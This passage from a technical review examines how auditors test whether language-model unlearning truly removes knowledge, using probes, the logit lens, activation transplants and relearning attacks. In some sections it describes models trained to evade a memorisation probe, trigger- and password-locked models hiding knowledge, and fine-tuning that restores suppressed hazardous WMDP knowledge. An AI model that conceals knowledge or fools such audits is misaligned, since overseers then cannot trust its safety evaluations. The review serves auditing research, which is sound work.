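where h_ℓ is the vector after block ℓ. After the last block, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

### Linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on these vectors. Suppose a model has learned where some invented people were born, and every birthplace is one of 12 cities. The auditor prompts the model with a person's name and "was born in the city of", records h_ℓ at the last token, and trains the probe to predict the city. The probe gives each city c the score

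w_c · h_ℓ + b_c

and picks the city with the highest score. Training adjusts only w_c and b_c and leaves the model unchanged. The auditor then tests the probe on people left out of its training, because a probe could otherwise memorise which name goes with which city. If its accuracy on new people is well above 1 in 12, the model's activations contain the city.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step to an earlier vector:

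scores_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

LayerNorm is the rescaling step. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the lens output is the prediction the model would make if the remaining blocks added nothing. If the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after block 20 of 28 but the final output gives it 0.001, the last eight blocks are suppressing the answer.

The lens can miss an answer that the middle layers encode differently from the last layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that one source of error is the lens applying the final layer's rescaling to vectors from other layers. A variant called the tuned lens first learns a translation from each layer to the last.

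In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single vector can carry the answer. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU and another on TOFU without 5 per cent of the data. The second model predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the missing answers, many of which are probably easy to guess. When they replaced one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from the first model, it predicted all the tokens. The second model had never learned these facts, so the answer must have come from the transplanted vector. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between prompts, so an auditor who checks only one layer may miss it.

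### Models with known contents

A probe may find nothing because the fact is gone or because the probe is too weak to find it. To tell which, Kaleem built models with known contents and checked whether each measurement could distinguish them (*Compared to What?*, 2026). The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people: 48 to forget, 60 to retain and 48 whom no model was taught about. Kaleem used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million).

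| Model | How Kaleem made it | Does it hold the 48 facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | fine-tuned on the forget and retain people | yes |
| Never-taught | fine-tuned on the retain people only | no |
| Frozen-layer | the full model, unlearned with NPO while most of its layers stayed fixed | yes, in the fixed layers |

The never-taught model is a retrained reference. In the frozen-layer models, Kaleem froze the first 9 or 11 of GPT-2's 12 blocks and the first 21 or 27 of Qwen3's 28. Those blocks compute exactly the same vectors as in the full model, so any fact readable from them before unlearning is still readable afterwards.

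To avoid confusing forgetting with damage, Kaleem used the first checkpoint of each unlearned model that met three conditions. The model answered at most 15 per cent of the questions about forgotten people correctly, kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy on retained people, and had a perplexity on ordinary text at most 20 per cent higher than the full model's.

Kaleem also measured relearning gain by fine-tuning a model on facts about half of the forgotten people and recording how much its accuracy rose on the other half. The control was fine-tuning on people the model had never been taught about. One invented person's birthplace reveals almost nothing about another's, so a large gain suggests that the weights still held the facts.

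Each measurement gives every forgotten person a score. The AUROCs below compare the frozen-layer models' scores with the never-taught model's:

| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions in the training phrasing | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to paraphrased questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probes | 0.81–0.91 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 |

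The answers hardly distinguished hidden facts from absent ones, but the internal measurements and relearning did distinguish them. Kaleem also ran all of these measures except relearning on two more never-taught models, trained with other random seeds, and their scores were mostly between 0.44 and 0.56.

The full model also helped catch errors in the audit. In an earlier version of the analysis, a fault in how Kaleem's code padded prompts made it look as if the full GPT-2 model contained only 38 per cent of the forget facts. After the fix, the analysis found all of them. Without a full model to check against, an auditor whose code had the same fault could have mistaken the error for forgetting.

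Fine-tuning may often leave a model in a state like that of the frozen-layer models. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but they could still interpret them in a prompt until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to losing the internal representation was inversely proportional to its square, so a lower learning rate widens the gap between the two. This was ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty on the dropped rules, so the result may not carry over to NPO or RMU.

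### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the same measurements to models that NPO and RMU had unlearned without any frozen layers. The AUROCs against the never-taught model were:

| Measurement | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

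Kaleem reports that models unlearned with RMU or NPO relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never been taught them, although both methods looked like removal on the probes. Probe accuracy on Qwen3 was 10 per cent for RMU and between 11 and 17 per cent for NPO, compared with 10 per cent for the never-taught model.

The evidence for this is stronger for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people per model, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06 when there is no real difference, so the NPO values of 0.58 to 0.61 could be partly chance. Kaleem counted a value of 0.58 on paraphrased questions as no separation. All five NPO models scored above 0.5, but they share the same 48 people. Kaleem also measured relearning in only one never-taught model of each type.

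Kaleem also expressed the average gain on a scale where the never-taught model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. NPO scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on Qwen3, and RMU scored 3.2. The full model already answered nearly every question correctly and had little accuracy left to gain, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when its two end points are close together.

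If the relearning result holds, the disagreement plausibly arises because a probe reads activations, while relearning depends on the weights. Suppose one block detects a person's name and a later block uses that signal to add the city. Unlearning could break the link between them, and the activations would then no longer encode the city for the probe to detect. The later block would still store most of the association, and a little fine-tuning could repair the link. Kaleem similarly suggests that the weights may stay close to those of the full model even after the linear signal is gone.

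The comparison covers few models because the methods had trouble meeting Kaleem's conditions. RMU never met them on GPT-2 and barely met them on Qwen3. Most of the NPO runs on Qwen3 met them only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit from 20 to 35 per cent.

### Answers made too improbable

Every unlearned model in the study gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than the never-taught model did, an effect called over-suppression. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the right city an average log-probability of −9 nats, compared with −33 and −36 for the two NPO models. On Qwen3, NPO's averages were 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught model's, and RMU's was 8 nats below. The AUROCs were between 0.10 and 0.17, meaning that the unlearned model gave the right answer the lower probability in 83 to 90 per cent of pairs.

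Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right city by 10 to 17 nats for the 48 people whom no model was taught about. For the forgotten people, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. For RMU, the general damage was only about 1 nat and the further drop about 7.

Over-suppression is good evidence that somebody intervened, because a model that never learned a person's birthplace would be unlikely to give the true city such a low probability. It is much weaker evidence that the model still holds the fact. Suppose an invented woman was born in Cairo. If unlearning made all 12 cities equally improbable after her name, Cairo's low probability would not reveal her birthplace. But if unlearning made Cairo much less probable than the other 11, an auditor could identify her birthplace by looking for the least likely city, and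 the model would fail the information definition of removal.

Kaleem's measure does not separate these cases, because it compares the right city's probability with its probability in the never-taught model, not with the other cities' probabilities. In several of the unlearned models, the right city still ranked first among the 12 for about 15 per cent of the forgotten people. That would be surprising if only its own probability had fallen by tens of nats, so the other cities' probabilities probably fell too. The frozen-layer models were also over-suppressed, by 19 to 61 nats, so the measure can't distinguish a model known to hold the facts from one that may have lost them.

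The gap of 2.82 nats in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reflects retained knowledge and has the opposite sign to Kaleem's finding, although Kaleem says the two agree. Another result in that paper does agree with the finding, since gradient ascent and NPO made forgotten answers far less probable than they were under the retrained reference. *FaLW* (2026) reports the same for SalUn, another unlearning method.

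### Internal measurements that mislead

A large change in a model's activations can be misleading evidence of removal. Kaleem tested a rule that counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for the forgotten people as for the control people. LEACE, a mathematical procedure that removes all linear information about a chosen attribute, did not meet this threshold at any layer of GPT-2, even though probe accuracy afterward was zero. On Qwen3, one of the frozen-layer models met the threshold with 27 of its 28 blocks unchanged.

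The logit lens can also report removal when the answer is still there. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared it with a transplant test similar to the one in *TULIP*. They copied a vector from the unlearned model into the full model and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They then did the same with a vector from the retrained reference. For each layer, the share erased is

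drop with the unlearned model's vector / drop with the reference's vector

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at the ends. In one example the answer was "historical fiction", and the drops at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299 nats, so unlearning had erased 23 per cent of what the reference lacked. Over all layers, this test gave a score of 0.209, while the lens gave 0.801. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning had shifted the vectors into a form that the lens could not decode but the full model's later layers could.

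They also tested both measures on 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set. The transplant test separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.971 and the lens with 0.927. A measure of overall similarity between the models' activations reached only 0.648.

Low probe accuracy can be misleading too. On a test with two classes, an accuracy of zero is as informative as 100 per cent, because reversing every verdict makes them all right. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a model to defeat a probe for memorised text, and the probe's accuracy was zero. They recommend reporting the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. That figure cannot fall below 0.5, so it needs a baseline from shuffled labels. In one of their tests on a small set of texts, shuffled labels produced a highest reading of 0.929 or more in about 5 per cent of trials.

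An unlearned model may keep traces of the removed knowledge in its activations even if it behaves like a model that never had that knowledge. Rupa and Andy took a small model that had memorised some secrets and trained it to imitate one that had not. Its probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.000026, but a probe for memorisation still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated.

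### Measuring the remaining information

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, published in January 2026, tried to measure in bits how much information unlearning leaves. They asked how well the activations of the original and unlearned models reveal whether a text belongs to the forget set. The answer is yes or no, so the most that activations can reveal is one bit. They divided the original model's information into two parts:

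I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Y is whether the text belongs to the forget set, and B is the original model's activations. Residual knowledge is the part that the unlearned model's activations still share. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues trained a probe on each model and required the two probes to give the same predictions. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits, were:

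| | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned knowledge | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.81 | not reported |
| Residual knowledge | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The low value for the retrained reference is reassuring, but the other figures are inconsistent with the equation. I(Y; B) depends only on the original model, so the two rows should add up to the same total for every method. The totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, which suggests that the estimates are rough.

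The audit also measures membership, not the answers themselves. Residual knowledge did correlate with how easily fine-tuning reversed the unlearning, at 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score. However, RMU left the least residual knowledge in this audit and was the easiest to reverse in Kaleem's experiment, so a low score on a linear readout doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will fail to restore the knowledge.

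A more powerful readout may recover what a simple probe misses. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) copied each unlearned model's output layer and retrained the copy as a decoder that writes out forgotten answers from an earlier layer's activations. They trained it on 80 per cent of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. In one example, an NPO model dated an event to 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods they compared, but when the decoder wrote free text, it recovered considerably more forgotten information from RMU's activations than from NPO's.

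They also prove that a model's activations can contain information that doesn't show in its output. If a change to the final activation vector adds the same amount to every token's score, the output probabilities stay the same. A fact encoded only in the direction of such a change would never affect the output, but a retrained decoder could read it.

It is less clear how much their decoder recovered from the model and how much it learned from its own training. The main experiments include no decoder trained on a model that had never learned the facts. Zephyr-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, which is ample room to learn new facts. TOFU also has 20 questions about each author, so training on some of the answers could help the decoder guess others. Kaleem's probes avoided both problems because they were much smaller and each invented person had only one fact.

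### Concealment or erasure

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, from September 2026, comes to a more favourable conclusion about unlearning. Its method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner reads out several details of a crime, only one of them true, and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. The auditor shows the model a question with several answers and records the vector x_j at the end of each answer j. Each answer gets the score

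x_j · w

where w is the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers, taken from questions the model is known to answer correctly. The answer with the highest score is the one the model is said to recognise.

Recognition remained high in models with hidden knowledge. For a model trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, the method found the right answer 85 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent on questions outside the model's knowledge. For a model that needed a password, it found the right answer 93 per cent of the time. After RMU, recognition in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions outside its knowledge. The paper concludes that RMU had erased the knowledge.

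That conclusion depends on how the paper defines erasure. It classes knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. It acknowledges that light fine-tuning may restore some of the knowledge it calls erased. Under the information definition, any knowledge restored this way was only suppressed. The paper's measurements are consistent with Kaleem's. In both studies, a linear readout of an RMU model fell to about the level for facts the model never learned. The studies differ mainly on whether that drop is enough to call the knowledge removed.

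A test limited to prompts may suit a hosted model, but it is too weak for published weights. Even with prompts alone, the classification depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for prompts that elicit the knowledge. By the paper's own criterion, the RMU models that were broken by handwritten jailbreaks still contained concealed knowledge.

The method also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, since recognition is low in both cases. A model trained to evade the readout scored low while keeping its ability to answer, so a low score is not good evidence of removal if the developer may be deceptive.

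### From birth cities to hazardous knowledge

Each of Kaleem's facts was a single token from a list of 12, in models with fewer than 600 million parameters. A laboratory protocol has many steps, and the danger may lie in a quantity, a sequence or the skill of correcting a mistake. A probe needs a defined set of answers, so an auditor would have to break the protocol into separate questions. The probe could miss any part that no question covered. The lie detector paper used larger models and WMDP questions, but it also needed a list of candidate answers.

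The frozen-layer models also represent only one way of hiding a fact. The results for RMU suggest that a probe able to find knowledge in untouched lower layers may miss knowledge that unlearning has scattered or encoded differently.

The strongest comparisons in this work rely on a model that never learned the facts, which developers rarely have for knowledge from pretraining. When Lee and colleagues ran their transplant test without one, the ranking of 150 unlearned models stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.994). However, the scores no longer had a fixed upper end, so an auditor could tell which of two models had lost more knowledge, but not whether either had lost as much as retraining would remove.

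## Relearning tests

In a relearning test, an auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether it can again answer the questions it couldn't answer after unlearning. Anyone could do the same fine-tuning if the weights are published. The auditor doesn't have to know where the knowledge is stored, so the test can detect knowledge that a probe might miss because unlearning has scattered it across the network.

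When an unlearned model's score rises after fine-tuning, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have regained its old knowledge or learned the material from the fine-tuning data. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes an unlearned model on a virology textbook and its score on virology questions rises from 26 to 60 per cent. A model never trained on virology might also have reached 60 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

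Researchers can separate the two explanations in three ways. They can fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others, fine-tune it on text unrelated to the facts, or compare how fast it relearns the facts with how fast a model that was never taught them learns them.

### Testing facts that the fine-tuning left out

Deeb and Roger introduced the method of splitting the facts in 2024. They collect independent facts, so that none can be guessed from the others and the rest of the training data. Knowing the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, for instance, doesn't help anyone guess the year Pac-Man came out. The developer applies unlearning to all the facts. The auditor then divides them at random into a training part T and a held-out part V, fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. T contains no information about V, so if the model answers V better than chance,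 the answers must come from its weights.

Fine-tuning on T can help with V because unlearning often suppresses a whole topic or type of question at once. Once the model answers some of those questions again, the suppression tends to lift for the others too. In symbols, the developer looks for the unlearning method

U* = argmin_U max_A E[accuracy on V after A_T(U(θ))]

where A_T is an attack that may use the facts in T, and the average E runs over random splits. The best method is the one that leaks least to the strongest attack. Deeb and Roger try only one attack, fine-tuning, so their results are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

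Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three collections of facts from pretraining: the years of major events in the twentieth century, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a reduced version of WMDP called WMDP-Deduped. They pruned WMDP because some of its questions overlap. Two of them, for example, ask for the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Their strict filter kept 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They split each collection into five parts of 157 questions, used four for fine-tuning and one for testing, and then repeated the test with a different part held out.

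The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent. To summarise the results, they used the

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same fine-tuning)

The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on V to 30 per cent, fine-tuning on T raises it to 66 per cent, and the original model scores 72 per cent after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate is then 66/72, or 92 per cent.

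Guessing inflates the recovery rate. In the same example, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25 per cent on four-option questions by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 35 per cent. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies gives (66 − 25)/(72 − 25), or 87 per cent, which is closer to the share of knowledge that came back.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained questions also dropped to 25 per cent, fine-tuning still restored much of the forgotten material. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published.

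The date questions provide cleaner evidence than WMDP. On WMDP's biology questions, the longest option is often the right one. Fine-tuning on hundreds of multiple-choice questions could teach a model to pick the longest option, which would raise its score on the held-out questions even if all the facts were independent. The options in the date questions are all four-digit years, so a model can't use length to guess the answer.

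### Facts that the model learned in fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger could not check directly whether their historical dates were independent of one another, because no version of Llama exists that hasn't seen such dates in training. They instead created a fourth dataset, the birth years of people with random names, and taught it to the model by fine-tuning. As a control, they fine-tuned a Llama that had not been taught these birth years on T, and its best score on V was 31.2 per cent. A model that guesses on 157 questions will often score 3 or 4 points away from the 25 per cent expected by chance, and 31.2 per cent was the highest of several measurements, so the result is consistent with no leakage between the facts.

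For the birth years, the recovery rate was still high with RMU, but it was below 35 per cent with gradient ascent and with training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives at least 25 per cent, so hardly any of the knowledge had come back with these two methods, whereas they had only hidden the facts learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. A well-known date appears in many documents over a long pretraining run, so the model may store it in more places than a birth year learned through brief fine-tuning. If so, developers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will overestimate how robust it is. The same caution applies to tests that use TOFU's invented authors or the birth cities in Kaleem's experiments.

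Another possible explanation is that the historical dates were less independent than they looked. A model that retains the date of Franco's death can derive when Juan Carlos became king. Such leakage would raise recovery for the dates but not for random birth years. It can't fully explain the results, because RMU failed on the birth years as well. For the other two methods, though, one invented collection isn't enough to choose between the explanations.

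Small errors in the data can also change the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back for two of the three methods.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

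An auditor can also avoid teaching the answers by fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain them. Researchers use the term "benign relearning" for the return of forgotten knowledge after such harmless fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues concluded from a benchmark called BLUR that benign relearning works best when the text is close in topic to the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison was flawed because BLUR trained models for one pass through each collection of text, so they got more updates from the larger collections.

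Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every text and used the best score reached during those steps. They allowed 9 steps for Zephyr-7B on WMDP, 30 for Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, and 4 for Llama-3-8B on a benchmark of real-world knowledge. Most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much of the original model's answers as passages about Harry Potter did.

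They then used TOFU to find out what does matter. A Llama-2-7B model had to forget ten invented authors, and the target questions asked for an author's full name given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One fine-tuning set had other questions about the same authors. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but for authors the model was allowed to keep. Yoon and colleagues measured how alike two texts are in form by

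similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The same-wording set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the same-author set 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same-author set restored none of the forgotten names, even though the set contained them. Retraining on the same-wording set restored names after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but retraining on the same-wording set restored them completely.

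The reason seems to be that the forgotten answers all begin with similar stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had raised the loss on these phrases much more than the loss on the names. The model had largely unlearned how to begin the sentence. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the name again. This is a clear case of suppression, because the fine-tuning text could not have supplied the names.

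A smaller experiment tested the idea on scientific text. After Zephyr-7B had unlearned several paragraphs from a review of an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned it on text that kept the structure of those paragraphs but replaced the facts with nonsense. After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the enzyme almost as well as before unlearning. There were only five questions, and a language model graded the answers.

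Fine-tuning on unrelated text can't teach a model the missing facts, but it can make the model better at answering questions. In another Harry Potter test, fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds sometimes raised scores above their level before unlearning, and the gain beyond that level can't come from recovered knowledge about Harry Potter. The same fine-tuning would probably have improved the original model too, so comparing the relearned model with an untouched original overstates recovery. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids this problem because both models get the fine-tuning.

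### Comparing the speed of relearning

When the fine-tuning data do contain the target knowledge, a never-taught model shows how much of the improvement is new learning. *Erased, but Not Gone* applied this idea to image classifiers that had unlearned one class of images. The experiment gave each model five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes through them until the model recognised at least 90 per cent of new images of that class. Ten classifiers retrained without the class served as the comparison. The first column of results gives the number of runs that reached the target:

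| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | no recovery |

Models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D relearned faster than retrained models. All three SSD models recovered before any of the retrained ones, which would happen by chance once in 286 times. They also kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes.

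SCRUB's apparent recovery is the fastest, but it may not be real relearning, because a classifier that gives every image the same label also gets 100 per cent on that class and 0 on the rest. Most of the retrained classifiers could learn the class from five images, so the Amnesiac models, which couldn't, had become harder to teach than models that never saw it. They too differ from the retrained reference, and their failure to learn the class doesn't show that the old knowledge is gone.

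Deeb and Roger criticised earlier tests of relearning speed for lacking a baseline, which the retrained classifiers provide here. Their other criticism still applies, since a developer can score better on a speed test by making fine-tuning slower without removing anything. Kaleem's relearning test combined held-out facts with a never-taught control.

### How much training counts as teaching

Fine-tuning on a few examples can teach a model something new, although people often assume it can only uncover knowledge the model already has. Among the image classifiers, five images were enough to teach most of the retrained models a class they had never seen, though this took many passes and badly damaged their other abilities. An auditor can therefore conclude little from the amount of training without knowing how much a never-taught model would need.

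The amount of fine-tuning matters much less when the facts used for it are independent of the facts being tested. The answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits of information, so the answers to 157 questions contain at most 314 bits. Text about other facts supplies none of this information, however many times the model reads it. The auditor can therefore fine-tune for as long as it takes to undo the suppression. Deeb and Roger see this as the main advantage of their design over tests that fine-tune on the target facts, where the auditor has to stop early to avoid teaching the answers.

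Skills are harder to test. Someone who practises finding faults in one set of programs gets better at finding them in others, so randomly splitting programming exercises doesn't produce independent halves. Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, and they removed skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason. This limitation is serious because much hazardous knowledge consists of skills.

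To test whether a skill was removed, the auditor has to compare learning curves. Suppose an unlearned model solves half of the test problems after fine-tuning on 200 worked examples, and a never-taught model needs 10,000 to do the same. The unlearned model evidently kept most of the skill. If both needed about 10,000, unlearning would have left an attacker no visible head start. The two models should have the same size and general ability, or the comparison will measure how fast each one learns in general. For hazardous biology, the closest thing to a never-taught model is one pretrained on filtered data, such as those from O'Brien and colleagues.

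### Defences from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tried to build unlearning methods that survive these tests. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why forgotten knowledge comes back so easily. They analyzed Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and capture features that many texts share, while the many minor directions capture details of individual texts.

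For each direction v_k, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning the later fine-tuning reversed:

recovery ratio_k = [(h_u − h_r) · v_k] / [(h_u − h_o) · v_k]

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes in minor directions were more lasting. In a simplified linear model, Xiao and colleagues derive

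recovery ratio_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · t)

where σ_k² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If a dominant direction recovers 90 per cent of the way in 10 steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers about 2 per cent in the same time and needs 1,000 steps to reach 90.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training has to change the minor ones. They combined it with two older techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain blocks away from their original direction, and Sondej and Yang's CIR removes widely shared components from each training update. As an alternative to MCU, they tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

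Xiao and colleagues followed Deeb and Roger's design, using 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from a further filtered version of WMDP. They fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the questions for 100 passes and tested on the rest. Scores are the average probability, in per cent, that a model assigned to the right option. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after fine-tuning | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after fine-tuning |
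|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Gradient ascent and RMU failed much as they had in 2024. The last two methods largely resisted relearning and did little damage to the model's general performance. On the biology version, MCU lowered the MMLU score from 65.1 to 64.5, while RMU lowered it to 45.5. On the historical dates, where the original model had scored 68.4, fine-tuning raised the MCU model's score only from 25.9 to 30.9, while the RMU model recovered to 64.3.

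Xiao and colleagues conclude that MCU protects more reliably than SAM. The table supports this for biology, but SAM did better on cybersecurity. A fifth of the questions is only about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, too few to rank methods that differ by 3 to 5 points. MCU also made little difference without CIR. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after fine-tuning only from 54.6 to 53.9. The explanation based on minor directions may be correct, but most of the protection in these experiments seems to come from CIR.

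Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at their own defence. It fine-tunes the model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. After this attack, MCU scored 28.7 on cybersecurity and 28.0 on biology. They call the attack a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning, but it recovered less on cybersecurity. It also requires a copy of the original model, which an attacker could use directly instead.

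The other study changes a part of the model that most unlearning leaves alone. A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and words from the same subject tend to have related embeddings. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that this layer holds knowledge from which a model can rebuild the rest. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into shared features and identifies those that belong to the unwanted concept. It then edits each affected embedding e:

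e_new = e − δ · Σ (y_i · z_i)

where z_i is a feature of the concept, y_i is the amount of it in that embedding, and δ sets the strength of the edit. To remove Harry Potter, for example, EMBER takes the Potter-related part out of the embedding of "Harry" and leaves the rest, so the model can still discuss Prince Harry. It edits at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama-3.1-8B and 86 in Gemma-2-2B.

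Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, among them golf, Harry Potter and uranium, with 50 four-option questions for each. They fine-tuned the unlearned models for two passes on paragraphs about the concept, with the direct answers left out. Before any unlearning, Llama answered 84.4 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemma 73.3 per cent. CRISP and SNMF in the table are unlearning methods that find and suppress features of the concept in later layers.

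| Unlearning method | Llama, unlearned | Llama, after fine-tuning | Gemma, unlearned | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

EMBER reduced recovery in every case, but models unlearned with RMU and CRISP still regained a good deal. Only the combination of EMBER and SNMF came close to preventing recovery, with a gain of about 6 points on each model. SAM gave no improvement here. Suslik and colleagues attribute this to RMU and CRISP changing only a small part of the model, whereas SAM helps most when unlearning can adjust all the weights.

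It is unclear whether EMBER removes knowledge or makes it harder to reach. If the model no longer recognises the word "Hogwarts", it will fail questions about the school even if later layers still store the facts. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, such as Llama, fine-tuning corrects a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the fine-tuning text. Gemma normally uses one set of embeddings for both, and EMBER edits only the input side. Because the original vectors remain in the model, the edit counts as suppression under the information definition, and Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could use those vectors to undo it.

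Yoon and colleagues used a simpler remedy: before unlearning, they had a language model reword the forget set's questions in many ways, so that gradient ascent could no longer succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the same-wording fine-tuning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the forgotten names came back in their test. But the test used the same text that had worked against the stock phrases, and it counted an answer only if the full name appeared exactly, so it could have missed smaller remnants.

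### When the knowledge does not come back

If a relearning test doesn't recover the knowledge, the knowledge could be gone, or the auditor may not have tried hard enough. Deeb and Roger ran into this problem with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they had for other methods, and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor who tried fewer settings might have reported that the information was gone.

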